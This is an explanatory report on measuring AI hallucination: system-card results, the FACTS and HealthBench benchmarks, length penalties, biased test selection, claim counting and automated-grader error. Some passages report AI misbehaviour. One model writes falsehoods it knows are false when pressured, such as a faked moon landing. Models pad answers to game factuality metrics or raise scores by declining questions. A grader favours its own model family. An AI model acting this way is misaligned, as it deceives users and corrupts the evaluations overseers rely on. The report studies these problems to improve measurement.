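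A net score of 0.37 can sound respectable even though the model got more than one question in five wrong. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead, only the two Mythos models in the table would score above zero, and the other four would have scored higher by declining every question. These are hard questions answered without web search, so the shares of wrong answers don't carry over to everyday use.

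Even on "hallucination rate", a model that gives fewer wrong answers can score worse. Artificial Analysis, which created the benchmark, calculates this rate by dividing wrong answers by all answers that were not correct. On Anthropic's figures, the rate is about 50% for Sonnet 5 and 79% for Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 gave fewer wrong answers. Mythos 5 rarely lacked the answer, but it usually guessed when it did. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the same pattern in Artificial Analysis's results, where Fable 5 ranked first of all the models for correct answers but 15th for avoiding wrong ones when it should have declined to answer. The first ranking matters more to people whose questions are within the model's knowledge, and the second to people who ask about obscure subjects.

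### When a developer reports that its newer model is worse

Developers' system cards include several results in which a new model makes more errors than an old one, so developers do not use the cards only to make their products look good.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini included results from PersonQA, its internal test of facts about people. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. The share of correct answers rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3, so an accuracy score alone would have shown an improvement and missed the increase in hallucinations.

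Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer AA-Omniscience questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Anthropic could have claimed progress by reporting only accuracy, but it put the lower net score in the executive summary of the 212-page card, where readers were likely to see it.

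In the same summary, Anthropic discloses that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The evidence comes from MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs when a user or operator pushes it to. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write, for instance, that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it recognized the claim as false and judged the request "low-harm". A question bank would miss this behavior, because a model can answer every factual question correctly and still write falsehoods on request.

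Anthropic was also candid about Sonnet 5. It wrote that it had flagged the second half of the model's training run as unhealthy and that the problem might have affected the AA-Omniscience results.

These disclosures are good evidence against the crudest suspicion about internal testing, but they don't reveal what a developer chose not to measure or publish. Anthropic reported four closed-book tests and a false-premise test for Mythos 5 in June, but the factual-hallucination sections for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 use AA-Omniscience alone. Anthropic may have wanted a shorter card, and AA-Omniscience has the advantage that an outside company wrote it. But readers can't tell whether the newer models would have done better or worse on the tests those sections omit.

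Comparing scores between cards is unreliable here too. Mythos 5 had a net score of 0.53 in the Sonnet 5 card and above 0.57 in the September card. The difference may come from a change of questions, since Anthropic said in September that it used the public portion of the benchmark but did not mention this in June. It may also be ordinary variation between runs. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and their November card again covers honesty, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

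### Google's FACTS suite

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (December 2025) combines four tests. Parametric is a bank of closed-book questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Search contains questions that take several steps to research, and every model uses the same search tool so that no company gains an advantage from a better search engine. Multimodal contains questions about images. Grounding tests whether a model's answer stays within a long document it is given, so it measures faithfulness to the document rather than factual accuracy.

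The overall FACTS score averages all four. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8%, but its scores ranged from 83.8% on Search to 46.1% on Multimodal. The remaining 31.2% combines false statements, misread pictures and true statements that a document didn't support, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The separate scores are more useful. For example, Google announced that Gemini 3 Pro had cut the error rate on Search by 55% compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and anyone could check on the leaderboard that the rate had fallen from about 36% to 16%.

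Google published 3,513 of the questions and kept a similar number private. Outsiders can check the public questions for mistakes, and the private ones make it harder for a model to score well by memorizing answers. If a model does much better on the public questions, its training data probably included some of them.

The judges are language models. For the first version of Grounding, in December 2024, Google averaged the verdicts of three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to limit any bias toward answers from a judge's own model family. A judge first checks whether the answer addresses the request, which prevents models from scoring well with safe but useless answers. Google has since updated the judges.

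Kaggle, a data science competition platform, holds the private questions, runs the models and hosts the leaderboard. Google has owned Kaggle since 2017, so this arrangement does not make FACTS independent of Google. When FACTS tests Gemini, Google controls who writes the prompts, runs the model, pays and publishes. Google also designed the grading, though it used rivals' models as judges. Strictly, FACTS meets none of the five conditions for an independent audit. When FACTS tests a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, Google is testing a competitor's model.

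I would still put more weight on a FACTS score than on a figure from a wholly private test, because Google would find it hard to bias 3,513 published questions toward Gemini without someone noticing. Google could do this more easily in the private half, and only Google could rule it out.

### How HealthBench turns physicians' criteria into a score

Arora and colleagues (2025) built *HealthBench*, OpenAI's main public test of health advice, for questions with no single agreed answer, such as "My father fell and has a headache, what should I do?" OpenAI generated most of the test's 5,000 conversations with language models, and drew others from doctors' attempts to make chatbots fail and from common health searches. It recruited 262 physicians, who between them had practiced in 60 countries and who wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria specific to the conversations.

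Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An automated grader checks whether the answer meets each one, adds up the points, and divides the total by the maximum available from the positive criteria. The final score is the average over all conversations.

Suppose the criteria for the father's headache are as follows (this example is invented):

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
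|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance if he vomits or becomes confused | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to watch him overnight | 6 | Yes | No |
| Asks whether he takes blood thinners | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends aspirin, which can worsen bleeding | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Answer A scores higher, although it contains the only dangerous recommendation. The rubric works as designed, because it measures overall quality and answer A is more thorough. But the 60% and 45% scores don't measure how accurate the two answers are.

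About a third of the HealthBench criteria concern accuracy, 39% concern completeness, and the rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions. A model could therefore raise its score considerably by giving more complete answers, without making fewer false statements. OpenAI's newer system cards report the total score without a separate figure for accuracy.

Soskin Hicks and colleagues (2026) introduced HealthBench Professional, which is aimed at clinicians. Physicians wrote its 525 conversations, which cover consultations, documentation and research. OpenAI now recommends it over the original HealthBench for measuring progress, because it believes the original is "approaching a noise ceiling", meaning that differences between the best models increasingly reflect chance and disagreements over grading. OpenAI also says that gains on the Professional version predict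 gains in its internal tests much better than gains on the original do, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Adjusting for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so a model can gain points by writing more, even if doctors and patients would prefer a shorter answer. To counter this, OpenAI subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On HealthBench Professional, the penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters.

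GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and its unadjusted score was 68.2. The calculation has three steps:

1. The answers exceed the 2,000-character baseline by 1,185 characters, which is 2.37 blocks of 500.
2. Multiplying 2.37 by 1.47 gives a penalty of 3.5 points.
3. Subtracting 3.5 from 68.2 leaves 64.7, the score that OpenAI reports first.

The adjustment is large enough to change which model ranks first, as in OpenAI's results for three of its models on both versions of the test.

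| Test | Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Astra leads on the Professional version with or without the length adjustment. On the original HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters, the older GPT-5.5 scores higher than both newer models before the adjustment and lower than both after it. Whether OpenAI's models improved on this test between GPT-5.5 and Astra therefore depends on how heavily long answers are penalized.

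The length adjustment also reverses the ranking of two companies' models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 74.2 on HealthBench Professional before the adjustment and 62.1 after it. Astra scored 68.2 before and 64.7 after. If Anthropic applied the same penalty, as its description suggests, Fable's answers averaged about 6,100 characters, nearly twice the length of Astra's.

Even the adjusted scores aren't strictly comparable, because each company ran its own tests. Anthropic used maximum reasoning effort, averaged five runs, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. A Claude model might grade Claude leniently, although Anthropic's own checks suggest this is a small problem. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, and it raised its scores by only 0.1 points out of 10 when told that another Claude had written a transcript.

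OpenAI designed both the benchmark and the penalty, and the penalty happens to favor its latest model. I don't think that makes it unfair, because the reasoning behind it is sound and OpenAI publishes the unadjusted scores, the lengths and the formula. Readers who think the penalty is too harsh can apply a different one. They can make this kind of adjustment to very few of the figures in system cards.

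### The September correction and what outsiders can check

The Astra scores above include OpenAI's correction of 22 September 2026, made 19 days after the release. OpenAI's notes on the correction don't give the old values, describe the misconfiguration, or mention whether the scores went up or down. Keeping the old values beside the new ones would have added one line. Without them, a hospital that had compared Astra with other models before the correction would know that its numbers were wrong, but it would need its own copy of the old card to find out by how much.

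Because OpenAI has published HealthBench and customers can use Astra, an outsider could in principle have found the mistake by running the test and getting a different score. Such a difference did appear on Toolathlon Verified, a public test of how well models use software tools. Anthropic's scores for two Claude models were about three points higher than those on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Anthropic traced the gap to runs that had crashed without producing anything, 8 of 324 for one model and 11 of 324 for the other. The leaderboard counted these as failures, and Anthropic left them out. Both choices are defensible, but no one could have noticed the difference if only Anthropic had been able to run the test.

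When a developer publishes a test, outsiders can also correct the answer key, as Google did with SimpleQA, and rescore old results with a different penalty for guessing. They can read the criteria and decide whether the test covers what they care about. A pediatrician, for instance, could test models on only the HealthBench conversations about children.

The main drawback of publishing a test's answers is that a model may learn them in training, or find them during the test if it can search the web. When Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard questions, it blocks dozens of websites, including discussion pages and copies of the dataset. A closed-book test stops a model from looking up answers but not from using ones it learned in training, and a developer can accidentally include the answers in its training data without finding out.

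## How prompt choice, claim counting and grader mistakes change the result

The choice of prompts, the way a tester counts claims and the grader's mistakes can each change a measured error rate by more than the real difference between two models. A developer can therefore publish an improvement that didn't occur, even if it keeps test answers out of the training data and reports every number honestly. These problems apply equally to outside audits.

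### Testing a new model on an old model's failures

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts and each gets 100 wrong. They are equally accurate, but both fail on only 20 of the prompts.

| Illustration | New model wrong | New model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Old model right | 80 | 820 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A tester now collects the old model's 100 failures and runs the new model on them. The new model gets 20 wrong, which looks like an 80% reduction in errors because the test leaves out the 80 prompts on which only the new model fails. If the tester had started from the new model's failures instead, the old model would have appeared to make 80% fewer errors.

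When two models are equally accurate, the size of the false improvement depends only on how many failures they share. If they failed on exactly the same prompts, the apparent reduction in errors would be zero. If their failures were unrelated, the new model would fail on about 10 of the 100 prompts that the old model got wrong, and the apparent reduction would be 90%.

Random variation adds to the problem. Suppose a model always fails on 50 prompts and fails half the time on another 100. One run produces about 100 failures, 50 from each group. If the same model retries the prompts it failed, it will fail on all of the first 50 and about 25 of the others, so it appears to improve by about 25% even though it hasn't changed. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one removes this effect, but the test still omits prompts on which only the new model fails.

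A user-flagged set is most biased when the flagged errors came from the baseline model. If they came from a much older model, the prompts weren't selected for the errors of either model being compared, so most of the bias should cancel. Some will remain if the baseline is more similar to the older model than the new model is. OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of "our prior models", so the size of the bias in its results is unknown. The bias probably isn't the main source of the reported gains, since in May 2026 the reduction in errors was smaller on the user-flagged set than on the high-stakes set.

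The tester can remove the bias by drawing a fresh random sample from all conversations, whether or not any model failed on them, and running both models on every prompt. In the first illustration, each model would then get about 10% wrong. OpenAI's 2025 trials on sycophancy used a random sample of live answers. The disadvantage is that most randomly chosen prompts produce no errors, so the tester needs many more of them.

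Testing both models on their pooled failures also compares them correctly. In the first illustration, the pool has 180 different prompts, and each model fails on 100 of them, or 56%. That is far above the true 10%, but the two rates are equal, as they should be. A developer can't collect the new model's failures from users until after release, so this method comes too late for a launch announcement.

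Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the bias that arises when test makers keep only the questions that most models in a panel get wrong. Li proves that counting a model's own answers in this selection can never raise its score on the remaining questions, as long as the tester scores those same answers. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, being in a panel of eight lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points, compared with 0.39 points for a panel of 96. Scoring new answers to a reworded version of the same tasks reduced the loss with eight models to 1.24 points. Models outside the panel lost about 0.7 points when models from the same family made up half of it.

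These losses are modest, and on the released benchmark BigCodeBench-Hard, Li couldn't establish that any two models had changed places in the ranking. But the loss shrank roughly in proportion to the size of the panel, so it should be largest when a test set is built from a single model's failures. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had already warned that filtering against one model can be unfair to other models built on the same base.

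Filtering test questions with one model can give a misleading picture of whether other models can guess the answers. Ovcharov (2026), *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered a Ukrainian bank of exam questions for judges to remove those a model could answer from the four options alone. Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the filter and kept 8,128 of 11,990 questions. With the question hidden, Haiku then scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, which made the set look clean. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Part of that gap reflects GPT-5.6's greater ability, but Haiku scored below chance because of the selection.

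Outside benchmarks have the same weakness. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the groups on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worst. Selecting whole groups by the three models' average score reduces the bias against them, but any later model still has a small advantage.

### Counting claims and answers

For a given claim-level error rate, the response-level rate rises with the length of the answers. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent. A ten-claim answer then has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a twenty-claim answer has an 18.2% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰). A developer could therefore cut the response-level rate by 47% just by shortening the model's answers from twenty claims to ten.

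Errors aren't usually independent. If false claims always came in pairs, only 5% of ten-claim answers would contain any. But long answers can be worse than the formula predicts. *FActScore* (2023), an early test of model-written biographies, found that later parts of an answer were significantly less accurate than earlier parts for every model tested. Those models made far more errors than current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

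Longer answers can lower the claim-level error rate, though, if the extra claims are easy. For example, if an answer about a drug makes ten claims and one is false, the error rate is 10%. If the model then adds ten safe statements, such as that the drug is a medicine and that doctors prescribe it, one claim in 20 is false and the rate falls to 5%. The patient still reads the same false statement, and the response-level rate doesn't change.

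*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that obvious or repeated claims can inflate a model's score. A biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score, and models trained to write obvious or repetitive text had over 80% of their claims confirmed while conveying almost no knowledge. The paper proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another.

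Developers can also cause padding by accident when they train a model to score well. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026) retrained a model with five published methods for reducing factual errors. One method rewarded any claim that evidence supported, relevant or not, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. Across the methods that produced long answers, removing such claims lowered the share of correct claims by 4 to 15 percentage points. None of the five methods was significantly better overall than the original model on the shared tests.

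Amatya and colleagues also found that one publicly released model declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. The metric ignored refusals, so the model's score rose automatically, from 2.0% to 5.7%, as it answered fewer questions.

The way a grader divides text into claims can change the error rate, even for a single sentence. In "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912", the second date should be 1911. The error rate is 100% if the grader counts the sentence as one claim, and 50% if it counts one claim for each prize. If it also counts "Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Curie won two", the rate is 25%.

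A tester can expose most of these effects by reporting the number of false claims and the number of relevant true claims per answer, as well as the rate. But this requires judging which claims are relevant, and Amatya and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that relevance filters also discard claims that deserve checking.

### When the grader makes mistakes

An automated grader can miss a false claim or wrongly flag a true one. Let *p* be the true claim-level error rate, *s* the share of false claims that the grader catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it correctly passes. The rate that the tester observes is then

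observed rate = *s*·*p* + (1 − *f*)·(1 − *p*)

The first term is the false claims the grader catches, and the second is the true claims it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to an old model and two possible successors.

| Illustration | *p* | *s* | *f* | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 0.8 | 0.98 | 3.20% | 1.92% | 5.12% |
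| New model, half as many errors | 2% | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.60% | 1.96% | 3.56% |
| New model, same number of errors but harder to spot | 4% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.00% | 1.92% | 3.92% |

If the new model really makes half as many errors, the observed rate falls from 5.1% to 3.6%, and the tester reports a 30% reduction instead of 50%. The reduction looks smaller because the grader wrongly flags about as many true claims as before. It would flag 2% of claims even if a model made no errors.

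If the new model makes just as many errors but the grader catches only half of them, the observed rate falls to 3.9%, and the tester reports a reduction of about 23% that didn't happen. This could occur if a newer model's mistakes are more plausible, concern more obscure facts, or resemble the grader's own misconceptions. Conversely, if *s* stayed at 0.8 but the grader became harsher and *f* fell to 0.96, the unchanged model's observed rate would rise to 7.0%, making it look 38% worse.

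Whether a grader overstates or understates the error rate depends on the rate itself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the error rate at which missed errors and false alarms cancel out. For a grader that catches 80% of false claims (*s* = 0.8) and passes 98% of correct ones (*f* = 0.98), that rate is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.2), or 9.1%. The grader reports too many errors below that rate and too few above it, so it understates the difference between a model below 9.1% and one above it.

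A single accuracy figure for the grader, such as OpenAI's 75% agreement with human checkers, isn't enough to work out how its mistakes change the result. If 4% of claims are false, a grader that approves every claim is right 96% of the time but catches no errors.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which differences in grader accuracy reversed a comparison. On biology questions with known answers, the small model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two automated graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and their margins of error did not include the true difference. Fiedler chose biology as a contrast to a subject with fewer such problems, so the reversal is not typical. But even in mathematics, where the two models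 were nearly tied, both graders gave Qwen a clear lead.

### How much information 10,000 claims contain

Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so a test with 10,000 claims is less precise than it sounds. If a model confuses two court cases, it will probably get the judge, the date and the ruling wrong. Statisticians call such a group of claims a cluster.

For example, an evaluation might check 500 answers of 20 claims each and find an error rate of 5%, with a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer.

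1. The clustering inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8.
2. Dividing 10,000 by 4.8 gives about 2,080, the number of independent claims that would carry the same information.
3. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,080), or 0.48 percentage points.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 0.9 points, so the plausible range runs from 4.1% to 5.9%.

Treating all 10,000 claims as independent would give a margin of error of only 0.4 points. Doubling the length of each answer to 40 claims raises the equivalent number of independent claims only from 2,080 to about 2,270, while doubling the number of prompts raises it to about 4,170. A developer therefore needs to publish the number of prompts, even if it also publishes the number of claims.

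The effect varies widely in practice. Evan Miller of Anthropic compared the two calculations on real results in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, and on another it was 1.10 times.

A relative reduction is less certain than the two error rates it compares. Suppose a new model scores 2.5% on a test of the same size, half the old model's 5%. The standard errors are 0.34 points for the new model and 0.48 for the old, or 13.7% and 9.6% of their rates. Combining these percentages as √(13.7² + 9.6²) gives a standard error of 16.7% for the ratio of the two rates. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 31% to 64%. "50% fewer errors" would be an accurate summary, but the data would also be consistent with a reduction of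 about a third or two thirds.

Miller recommends comparing the models prompt by prompt to narrow the interval. Some prompts are hard for both models, and taking the difference on each prompt removes that shared variation. If each model's rate has a margin of 0.9 points, the difference between them has a margin of 1.3 points when the results are treated as unrelated. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison reduces that margin to 0.9. OpenAI already uses a paired method, the McNemar test, for disallowed content in its GPT-5.5 Instant card. The test uses only prompts on which exactly one model fails. In the 1,000-prompt illustration, it would compare 80 prompts that only one model failed with 80 that only the other failed, and correctly find no difference.

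Small samples need different statistical methods, which matters most for outside audits that rely on expensive experts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual error bars are unreliable below a few hundred data points, and gives the example of a published benchmark with 20 questions. If a model got all 20 right, the standard formula would give a margin of error of zero, even though a model that gets 14% of questions wrong has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

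The *evalci* (2026) library can calculate clustered and paired confidence intervals from a table of results, but according to its documentation, most researchers still report scores without error bars.

### Correcting the rate with human grades

A tester can correct for the grader's mistakes by having people check a random subsample of the claims it graded. The oldest method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, rearranges the formula for the observed rate:

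*p* = (observed rate − (1 − *f*)) ÷ (*s* + *f* − 1)

The human grades can be used to estimate *s* and *f*. In the illustration, the old model's corrected rate is (5.12% − 2%) ÷ 0.78 = 4%, which matches its true rate. The corrected rate for the better of the two new models is (3.56% − 2%) ÷ 0.78 = 2%, so the correction recovers the full 50% reduction.

The method fails if the tester measures *s* and *f* on the old model's answers and applies them to a new model whose errors are harder to spot. The new model's true rate is still 4%, but the correction turns its observed 3.92% into (3.92% − 2%) ÷ 0.78, or 2.5%, which increases the false reduction from 23% to 38%. With the right value of *s*, the correction would give (3.92% − 2%) ÷ 0.48, or 4%. The same failure occurred with real models in Fiedler's biology test, where using the same estimate of a grader's accuracy across models widened Gemma's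 false deficit to 33.0 points with one grader and 21.8 with the other.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that estimates the grader's average bias directly. Suppose people check 1,000 of the old model's claims and find 40 false, while the grader flags 51 of the same 1,000. The grader overstates the rate by 1.1 percentage points, so the tester subtracts 1.1 from the 5.1% it observed on the whole set and gets 4.0%. A later version, PPI++, gives the automated grades more weight when they track the human ones more closely.

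Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The margins below, calculated from the published formulas, show how much the choice matters for the old model in the illustration. They assume 1,000 independent human-graded claims and an automated sample so large that it adds no further uncertainty.

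| Method (illustration) | 95% margin around 4% |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 1.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.0 points |
| PPI++ | 0.9 points |

With errors this rare, the Rogan-Gladen correction is slightly worse than ignoring the automated grades. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on a real test of which chatbot answers people prefer, and none was accurate enough for the corrected result to beat human grading alone, although one was on an easier test.

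Better methods save a limited number of human grades. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number a tester needs falls by a fraction of roughly *R*², the share of the variation in human grades that the automated grades explain. In the illustration, *R*² is 0.48, so a tester would need about 520 human grades instead of 1,000.

Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan-Gladen method remains accurate when the human-graded sample has a different error rate from the test, as long as *s* and *f* stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes inaccurate in that case. For example, subtracting the old model's 1.1-point bias from the better new model's observed 3.6% would give about 2.4%, not the true 2%.

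The safest course is to have humans grade a separate sample for each model, as Fiedler recommends, and to publish *s* and *f* for each with their margins of error. In the biology test, PPI++ with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8. For graders this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for a more favorable correction.

A tester who knows only roughly how good the grader is can still report a range for the true error rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a correction based on limits on the grader's accuracy. Those limits need to be tight. For example, if *s* lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and *f* between 0.97 and 0.99, an observed rate of 3.6% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 5.3%.

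All of these corrections rely on the human grades being correct. If the human checkers miss a quarter of the false claims, a true rate of 4% will be measured as 3%, however large the sample. This is a serious concern for factual errors because OpenAI found in 2025 that when its grader and human checkers disagreed, the grader had often caught a real error the people had missed.

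## How accurately automated graders find factual errors

OpenAI has not published how often the grader behind its GPT-5 results misses false claims or wrongly flags true ones, so outsiders can't correct those results for the grader's mistakes.

### OpenAI's check of its own grader

For the August 2025 system card, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted from answers. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans".

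This is reasonable evidence that a grader with web access can catch errors that people overlook, but it doesn't establish how accurate the grader is. OpenAI doesn't report the number of claims, the people's qualifications, or how many of the disagreements were missed errors and how many were false alarms.

The 75% agreement rate probably doesn't describe an ordinary mix of claims either. In the same test, the grader found errors in at most 12.9% of any model's claims. Even if people had disagreed with every one of those findings, they would have had to reject at least another 12% of all claims, which the grader had accepted, to reach 25% disagreement. That is hard to reconcile with the grader finding more errors than people did. OpenAI most likely filled the sample with claims that the grader had flagged. This is a sensible way to study rare errors, but the agreement rate on ordinary answers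 could be quite different.

The review of disagreements is not independent confirmation, because OpenAI built the grader and benefits if people trust it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers knew which verdicts were the grader's. The review also can't find errors that both the grader and the person missed, such as an invented court case that both accepted. A stronger check would have outsiders review a sample of agreements as well, without knowing who gave which verdict.

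### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high simply because most claims are true. Suppose a grader and a person each call 90% of claims true, but choose them at random. They will still agree on 82% of the claims (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this effect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree. If the grader and the person in the example agreed on 90% of claims, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. In a sample where each calls half the claims true, chance agreement is 50%, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.50, slightly higher than the kappa for 90% agreement in the example.

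In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three people saw a grader's verdict on each claim in 100 answers and marked whether they agreed. They agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. But the third person's objections matched those of the other two hardly more often than chance, and the paper warns against taking the percentages at face value. People who see a verdict first may also defer to it. OpenAI avoided that problem by having people judge claims independently of the grader.

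### SAFE and later claim checkers

OpenAI's validation closely resembles an earlier one at Google DeepMind. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, a grader that splits a long answer into single facts and checks each with Google searches. SAFE agreed with paid crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If that proportion holds for all the disagreements, the crowdworkers were wrong about at least a fifth of the facts, so outperforming them was a modest achievement. The researchers who judged the disagreements had also built SAFE.

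*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that another grader, BAFE, agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did. SAFE used only the short snippets on Google's results pages, which can lack context or repeat the same misleading text. In one case, such snippets led to the false conclusion that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

Amatya and colleagues checked a newer grader, VeriScore, in more detail. Two of the researchers labeled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Those verdicts matched the researchers' consensus on 84% of the claims (kappa 0.65), while the researchers agreed with each other on 78% (kappa 0.50). The researchers judged that 24 of the 300 weren't factual claims.

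On claims where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the errors it reported were not errors by the researchers' standard. The claims came from versions of a small model that makes many mistakes. On a more accurate model, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the reported errors.

### Missed errors and false alarms

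Two studies allow separate estimates of missed errors and false alarms, and their results are very different. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared automated graders with people on claims from AI search tools. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a project to build open medical models, compared two automated graders with a clinician who had checked 60 items of medical training data. The false-alarm figures in the medical rows are calculated from *MeditronFO*'s reported kappas.

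| Material | Grader | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI search, 101 claims | Gemini 3 Flash | 46 of 46 | 3–5 of 55 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 45 of 46 | 3–5 of 55 |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 of 46 | 6 of 55 |
| Medical data, 60 items | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 of 6 | 9 of 54 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 3 of 6 | 7 of 54 |

The search study counted unsupported claims as errors, while the clinician looked for factual errors in medicine. Checking a claim against a given source is usually easier than judging whether medical advice is correct. The medical result is also imprecise because it rests on six errors that one clinician found.

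The search result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers chose a sample in which Gemini 3 Flash had rejected about half the claims. It made no mistakes on the 50 or so claims it accepted, but with so few, as many as 6% of the claims it accepts could be false. In ordinary answers, a grader might accept 95% of claims. If 6% of those were false, it would miss more errors than it caught. Measuring how many errors a grader misses therefore requires checking many of the claims it accepts, which is tedious because nearly all of them will be true.

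The people in the search study also differed in strictness. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a second annotator, working on a different sample, considered supported. The researchers attributed this to GPT-5.2 applying the rule against overstatement more strictly than the annotator.

Most of these studies cover medicine or general knowledge, and none measures how well graders check legal or financial claims. A grader that can confirm a drug's approved dose may fail to detect that a later ruling has overturned a court decision. OpenAI's 75% is a single figure for ChatGPT conversations, without separate results for law or finance.

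### HealthBench's grader and its physicians

OpenAI's validation of HealthBench, its rubric test of health advice, is much larger. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed its 60,896 judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Usually two physicians judged each case, deciding whether an answer met a criterion.

Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so raw agreement would be misleading here too. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which *LiveMedBench* (2026) also recommends when one verdict dominates. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it marks as met. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the equivalent score for "not met". A grader that always gave the verdict "met" would get only 0.44.

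OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, so the standard it matched is inconsistent. The validation also covers only 34 general criteria, whereas a HealthBench score depends mostly on tens of thousands of criteria written for particular conversations.

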